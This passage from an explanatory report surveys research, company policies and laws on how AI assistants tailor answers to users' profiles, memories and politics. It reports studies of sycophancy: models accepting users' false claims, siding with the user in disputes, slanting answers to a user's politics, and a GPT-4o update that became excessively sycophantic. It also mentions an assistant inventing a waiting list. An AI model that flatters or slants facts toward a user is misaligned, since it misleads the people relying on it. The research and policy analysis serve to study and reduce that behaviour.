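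An assistant can pass a test of neutrality by saying little of substance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the examples of a short, generic reply and a long one that lists facts about both sides but refuses to assess them. It therefore scores replies on helpfulness as well as neutrality.

Questions of value are harder, because it isn't always clear that two users should get the same answer. *PersistBench* (2026) avoids the problem by limiting its test of sycophancy to questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs. Timoneda instead set a target in advance for abortion and Catalan independence, counting answers between 4 and 6 on a 10-point scale as neutral. Demir and colleagues sorted their prompts into those where both people should get the same answer, those where the answer must differ, and those where either is acceptable. They acknowledge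 that these labels rest on contestable value judgements.

Sometimes an assistant can make its value judgement explicit. It could tell both the farmer and the student that the tariff has worked if the aim is to protect steelmaking, but probably not if it is to increase total employment. If the farmer has said he cares most about national self-sufficiency, the assistant can discuss that aim more without changing its estimates. This works less well when the user wants a recommendation, as with the woman deciding where her grandmother should live. Two families with the same flat and income could reasonably get different advice if they have said they want different things.

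### Keeping the profile out of the answer

The simplest remedy is to withhold the user's profile when it could do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers may need to do this when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement, but they didn't test a system that decides when to withhold it. Withholding the profile would remove the increase in inappropriate agreement that they measured, but models also agreed inappropriately without a profile. The assistant would also have to recognise that the user was wrong, and a model that could do this reliably might have less need to withhold the profile.

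A more selective method removes only the details that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues, who had found that Llama 3.3's accuracy varied with the user's stated identity, built a system that works in three stages:

1. It applies the relevance check described earlier to each mention of the user's identity and deletes those that don't matter.
2. It answers the rewritten question.
3. If wanted, it adapts the style of that answer to the user and checks that the meaning hasn't changed. If the meaning has changed, it returns the neutral answer.

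The researchers tested three open models with 18 identities and measured how far each identity's score was from the average. The first two stages reduced this variation by 77% on questions about common misconceptions, 89% on general knowledge, 73% on ambiguous questions and 57% on refusals of harmful requests. The 89% is mostly due to one model with unusually large variation, and for Llama the reduction was about half.

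The system did not measurably reduce accuracy. With it, Llama answered 80.5% of the questions about misconceptions correctly, compared with 80.3% when nobody had mentioned an identity. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of 500 rewritten questions, but the system made mistakes, such as removing the word "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

The third stage shows why the order matters. When the researchers simply told Llama to adapt its style to a high-school student or someone with a PhD, differences in answer quality grew on two of the three tests. When the system wrote the answer first and then adapted it, the reading level still changed substantially but the quality differed little. But the system only handles identities stated in the question, so it wouldn't stop a model from inferring the farmer's politics from his chat history.

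### Answering as if the user were unknown

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model can ignore what it knows when told to. They used 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over washing up. The model always saw both people's accounts in full. The researchers changed only which account was labelled "my side" and which came first, then asked the model to choose a side in one word.

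The label changed GPT-4.1's log-odds of choosing a given side by an average of 9.34, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by more than 10,000. Forcing a one-word answer probably exaggerates the effect, because models often assign nearly all the probability to one word. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person. A small Qwen model stayed strongly biased towards the user whichever instruction it was given.

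The researchers then tried a method they call self-blinding. The model can send a question to a fresh copy of itself, leaving out the information it is supposed to ignore, and read the copy's answer before replying. In the disputes, the copy saw labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Self-blinding left much less bias than any instruction did.

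Some bias remained because the models were more likely to follow the copy when it sided with the user. Christian and Mazor interpret this as deliberate sycophancy. It could also mean that the models treated the copy's answer as one more piece of evidence and weighed it against a view they already favoured.

The method isn't ready for everyday use. The models rarely consulted a copy on their own when judging disputes, and often left out necessary information when they did, so the researchers wrote the blinded questions themselves. Self-blinding also requires more computing and makes the user wait longer, though the researchers didn't measure either effect. A tariff question also needs a longer answer than "you" or "them". A blinded copy could supply the estimates and arguments, but the assistant could still slant them when rewriting them for the farmer.

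### Choosing which memories to use

Many assistants retrieve stored memories for each question, so another remedy is to filter out the ones that don't belong. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested how often memories intrude, using 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. The benchmark covers three faults:

- **Irrelevance:** the assistant brings up personal details that the question doesn't call for. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, while others only sound related.
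- **Sycophancy:** it accepts a false claim, confirms a memory that doesn't exist, or takes the user's side in a moral dilemma.
- **Repetition:** it gives similar answers to different questions because it keeps returning to the same memories.

Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2–61.1%, depending on the model and memory system. Sycophancy is only one of the three faults that count equally toward that score. But GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false claims fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. The systems often retrieved memories unrelated to the question, and the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

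Hu and colleagues then tested five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model answers. Some, such as reminding the model to consider whether each memory was relevant, improved the score by up to 20% but reduced performance by up to 8.5% on a separate test of remembering the user. Others preserved memory performance but improved the score by no more than 6.7%. None brought the score close to its level without memory. The models tested were small or are now dated, so current assistants may do better.

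Filtering can't restore information that the memory system never saved. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception or a dubious moral view, then tested the model on a related question. They counted how often it switched from an answer it had got right without context to the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, but 41.2% with memories from a commercial system called Mem0. The main cause seems to be that Mem0 stored the user's claim without the assistant's correction.

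The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test of recall.

| Memory | Switched to user's answer: moral questions | Switched to user's answer: science and medicine | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be wrong | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's replies also stored | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
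| Replaced by a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Only the warning reduced recall, and only slightly, so saving the assistant's corrections looks more promising than telling the model to distrust its memories. However, the summaries have no way to replace outdated information and could become contradictory as conversations accumulate. Storing the assistant's replies also sometimes made the system record the correction as the user's own opinion.

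### Asking for accuracy or balance

Instructions are easy to add, but their effects are inconsistent. Telling the model not to use the user's identity, the simplest comparison in Zhang and colleagues' study, reduced the variation between identities by 73% on general knowledge but only by about 10% on misconceptions and ambiguous questions, and it increased the variation in refusals by 32%. Giving the model a centrist persona isn't a substitute, since Fu and colleagues found that this hardly reduces how far users can sway the model.

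An instruction's effect also depends on what it asks for. In Costello and colleagues' study, telling models to be accurate made them worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence made it less accurate.

Instructing an assistant to present both sides can help with contested policies, and users don't seem to mind much. In a large study of Americans, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval compared with one-sided ones. However, average approval from either side rarely exceeded 70%, and models did worse when the question used charged language. On a settled factual question, giving both sides equal space would be misleading. The assistant in the tariff example should report the 8% estimate and its range, then present both sides on whether the tariff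 was worth its cost.

### Training for the same answer

Developers can also change the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting preferences from more representative groups of people and rebalancing the data so that training doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. They didn't train a model on such data, so the benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

Their experiment suggests that rewriting judge rubrics would help only a little. Even rubrics that favoured the opposite of values such as supportiveness lowered inappropriate agreement by just one percentage point compared with a neutral rubric. Developers should still avoid rubrics that reward validation.

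Some measures of personalisation could conflict with the swap test. The rubric in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) gives its highest score to replies that closely match the user's tone and likely preference and its lowest to replies that ignore the user's profile, so an assistant that rightly left a profile unused could score badly.

Consistency training addresses the problem more directly by teaching a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. In one version, the model answers a question without the cue and is then trained to give that answer when the cue is present. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that this made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. Training the model to keep its internal activations the same with and without the cue worked equally well.

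This method depends on the original answer being good. If a model's default answer about tariffs leans left, consistency training could lead it to give the farmer and the student the same slanted answer. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent, but also notes that such training has increased sycophancy in some models built for experiments.

Demir and colleagues tried to make answers equally good instead of identical. They used about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Ordinary training made a small Qwen model more helpful but also made its answers differ more between groups. This was partly because the reward model, which scores answers during training, gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man.

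Their most successful method scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. For a prompt about a woman, it takes the answers written for the matching man, changes "he" to "she", and compares the average scores:

gap = average score of answers written for her − average score of his answers, rewritten for her

If the answers for the woman average 6 and the rewritten answers for the man average 8, the gap is −2, which suggests that the model has learned to write better answers for men. Training penalises the square of this gap and of the corresponding gap under the man's prompt.

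The LLM judges rated the method highest, and it lowered the reward model's helpfulness scores little or not at all. Differences between groups still grew during training, but more slowly. Answers with equal scores can also differ in substance, since a tariff answer that leaves out the job cuts could score the same as one that leaves out the hiring. A program can change "he" to "she", but there is no equally simple way to turn an answer for a conservative into one for a progressive.

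### Letting users edit the profile

Some of these remedies work without the user knowing what the assistant has stored. The alternative is to show her the profile and let her change it. ChatGPT users can already review, update or delete memories, which could help when an entry is false, outdated or more personal than they would like. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that people who saw the profiles advertisers had inferred about them were often surprised, and used what they saw to reconsider or change the entries.

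However, the same study distinguishes stored memories from inferences, which go beyond what the user has stated. Deleting the entry "User is a conservative" won't stop an assistant from inferring a user's politics from notes about her church and hunting trips. Reading the profile also takes effort, and assistants write most entries without being asked.

A more accurate profile could even increase sycophancy, since only profiles that matched the user had much effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. Correcting errors might give the assistant a better idea of what the user wants to hear. Deleting the user's political opinions from the profile would probably reduce sycophancy more than recording them more accurately.

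Users can also correct a memory during the conversation. When Bensal and colleagues' simulated users accepted the assistant's correction, the rate at which Mem0 later led the model to repeat their mistaken moral view fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. This helps only users who realise they were wrong. A user who isn't sure can run a rough swap test by asking an important question with memory on and again with it off, ideally more than once each way. She can then look for facts that appear in only one set of answers.

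## What limits do developers and governments set?

A swap test needs a rule about which parts of an answer may vary with the user. OpenAI's rule for countries resembles the one for the farmer and the student. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a policy OpenAI published in February 2026, lets localization affect an answer's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented".

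The policy accompanies OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments versions of OpenAI's systems adapted to local languages, laws and norms. In Estonia, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. Few people would object to a history tutor that follows the national syllabus, but OpenAI also aims to reflect a country's values, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. In a country where most people think men make better executives, the rule would allow a localized assistant to explain that view, but not to change its account of how well women manage companies.

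The promise about facts covers products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions, so it may not be covered. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that Estonia has asked for different facts.

### Who may switch off balance?

The policy is based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version assigns each rule one of five levels of authority, which determine who can override it (OpenAI, 2025).

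| Level | Who can set the rule aside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No help with building weapons of mass destruction |
| System | Only OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The company that built the app, but not its users | A tutoring app's rule against giving pupils the full solution |
| User | Users or developers, by explicit instruction | Objectivity |
| Guideline | Users or developers, even by implication | Avoiding swearing |

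Under the objectivity rule, the model should emphasise the best-supported positions on factual questions. On most moral questions, it should describe the context and the main views without taking a side. It should give the strongest arguments for each position and more attention to positions with stronger evidence and wider acceptance. The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, which matters for localization because a view that is widely accepted in one country may be marginal in another.

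A user can switch off this balance, but only by asking. If she asks for the case against a wealth tax, the model should write it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity, so that any change is visible to the user. Writing "Answer from a conservative perspective" in a settings box would presumably count as an explicit instruction, but "I am a conservative" or a stored note about the user's church shouldn't. This is narrower than Altman's remark that the product should reflect a conservative user, unless he meant a user who had asked for that.

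A government's influence over answers depends on the product. In consumer ChatGPT, customization, personalization and localization must never override a rule above the guideline level, except for legal compliance. Objectivity is above that level, so OpenAI can't tilt answers merely because a government wants it to. OpenAI has also pledged never to use system messages, which outrank anything the user writes, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products.

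A government that builds its own app through OpenAI's API counts as a developer, so it has much more freedom. OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the limits on localization, but doesn't require them to. In one Spec example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry could presumably have its app defend government policy in the same way, provided it obeyed OpenAI's usage policies and the bans on manipulation and on eroding participation in civic processes.

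OpenAI argues in its defence that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That argument is less convincing for a school system, because pupils can't choose another supplier, though they could compare the school assistant's answers with those of consumer ChatGPT.

OpenAI replaced the Spec on 29 October 2026, but these answers still seem to hold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found no changes to the red-line principles, which include the clause on personalization and localization. The hierarchy was essentially the same, and users could still explicitly override user-level rules.

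### Rules for memory

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds rules for memories, past chats and other context. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the model should not use context "merely because it is available". It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. Preferences inferred from context can never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

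Another principle is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. This is close to a swap test, which would compare answers with memory on and off. The model should also answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. Cornelißen suggests checking this by asking the model why it personalized an answer. Comparing repeated answers would be a better check.

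According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also asks the model to work personal information into its answers silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it also makes tailoring harder to notice. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers. Cornelißen describes one in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and an email to her colleagues must not reveal it. A more useful example for political tailoring would be a user whose profile mentions her church and who asks whether the state should fund religious schools.

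The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always follow it. OpenAI says it usually writes the rules zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and that training can accidentally teach a model to break them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the Spec prohibited. This happened after OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

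The Princeton audit began two days after the new version appeared. Its participants didn't ask for partisan answers in the test questions, but answers with memory leaned slightly towards their parties. Unless they had asked for partisan answers elsewhere in their accounts, that shift conflicts with the objectivity rule in both versions.

### What other companies promise and test

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and character than on ranked rules. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even when the user won't welcome it. Businesses that build on Claude can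 change some of these defaults, as can developers who build on OpenAI's models.

The constitution's honesty rules apply more directly to tailoring, because they forbid Claude to create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. Claude could break them by giving the farmer one end of the range for steel prices and the student the other.

Anthropic tested chat models for political even-handedness in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair took opposing political perspectives. For example, one might ask for an essay supporting the Republican approach to healthcare and the other for an essay supporting the Democratic approach. An LLM judge compared the depth and quality of the two replies. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

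A model could do well on this test and still tailor its answers to users' politics. The paired requests wouldn't reveal whether a model that helps each side equally well when asked also gives conservatives conservative answers to neutral questions and liberals liberal ones.

OpenAI's measure of political bias, published in October 2025, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An LLM checked the answers for five faults, including dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, and covering one side more fully. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

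This tests one signal about the user, but changing the wording also changes the question. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, which also limits how informative OpenAI's estimate is that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed political bias.

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app call for balanced answers on political subjects unless the user asks for a particular view. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, so outsiders can see some of the company's instructions but not what a user's history adds to them. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that the model refused contentious topics less often and had a weaker political lean than Llama 3.3.

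The tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta vary the topic, the wording or the side that the user wants to hear from. None of them keeps the question the same and changes the user's profile, as a swap test would. OpenAI has since released a broader set of tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a measure of how well models follow the Model Spec. The set covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples, so it is a poor substitute for a swap test.

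### What the law requires

American and European laws affect parts of this problem, but none of the main ones requires a chatbot to give all its users the same facts.

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

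The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must put the principles into contracts for language models and obtain documents about how a model works and how people may use it. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

The order doesn't apply to the assistant that a private citizen uses at home. Even inside an agency, an official can ask for a conservative argument. A hidden slant based on an official's profile fits the exception less well. But the neutrality principle covers what developers build in intentionally, and much political mirroring seems to be a by-product of training. If the profile changed the facts in an answer, the truth-seeking principle would be more relevant.

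The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if a system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Another ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

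Most tailoring falls well short of this. It would be very hard to apply either ban to a slight lean like the one in the Princeton audit. A ban is more likely to cover the care-home assistant that invents a waiting list, if the family suffers a large enough loss. A system that targets people because they are in debt might break the second ban. That ban doesn't list recent bereavement, although a court might treat some consequences of bereavement as part of a person's social situation.

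The GDPR, in force since May 2018, applies to more ordinary tailoring because it regulates user profiles. It prohibits companies from processing data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers information that reveals such facts indirectly. A note that a user attends Mass every Sunday could therefore be protected even if it doesn't name her religion.

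The memory entries containing sensitive data that Dash and colleagues found need such a justification. Mentioning a political opinion in a chat isn't automatically explicit consent to storing it for later use. A separate switch like Anthropic's is closer to explicit consent in the legal sense, though whether a particular switch is sufficient depends on what users learn before they turn it on.

But data protection law doesn't settle what the assistant may do with a lawful profile. A user who has properly consented could still get an answer that leaves out the job cuts.

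### Can anyone be neutral?

Any law or company rule that requires neutrality has to define it. Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be completely neutral, because choosing its data, training it and designing the product all involve value judgements, and readers judge its answers from their own political positions. They propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality instead. For example, an assistant can refuse to answer, present several reasonable views or disclose its slant. A developer can treat all users uniformly or let the assistant reflect the slant of each request. A market with many different assistants may be more balanced than any one of them.

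These techniques conflict with one another. Reflecting each user's slant can strengthen the beliefs users already hold, though it may seem fair to both sides. OpenAI calls refusal a form of agenda that implicitly supports the status quo. Uniform treatment is the easiest to check, because a tester can compare the answers two users receive without deciding where the political centre lies.

### When the law removes a fact

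Treating all users the same fails when a country's law requires an assistant to leave something out. Democracies as well as dictatorships have laws that restrict information. European courts have required search engines to remove some accurate results about private individuals from searches for their names, and many democracies restrict reporting on criminal trials.

OpenAI promises that consumer ChatGPT will flag such omissions in every response they affect. The notice will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also identify any information it adds.

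Suppose a government bans any mention of a massacre by its army, and a student asks what happened in the capital that year. If the answer came with a notice about legal restrictions, she would at least know it was incomplete and could look elsewhere. Without one, she might conclude that nothing important had happened. But a notice can't restore the balance of facts promised in the policy. An answer that described the protesters' violence and omitted the army's would be badly misleading even with a notice.

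The Model Spec says that no topic is off limits. In its example, a model asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and explain that China censors information about them. But this rule was only a guideline in the October 2025 version, and the exception for legal compliance would allow a localized assistant to omit this information, and even facts that a higher-ranking rule protects.

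A government that wanted to hide the massacre might also ban the notice. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise or withdraw the product, and it hasn't specified in its policy which it would choose. Withdrawal would avoid giving students a censored history under a trusted name, but they would lose the product's help with chemistry, English and everything else the law allows.
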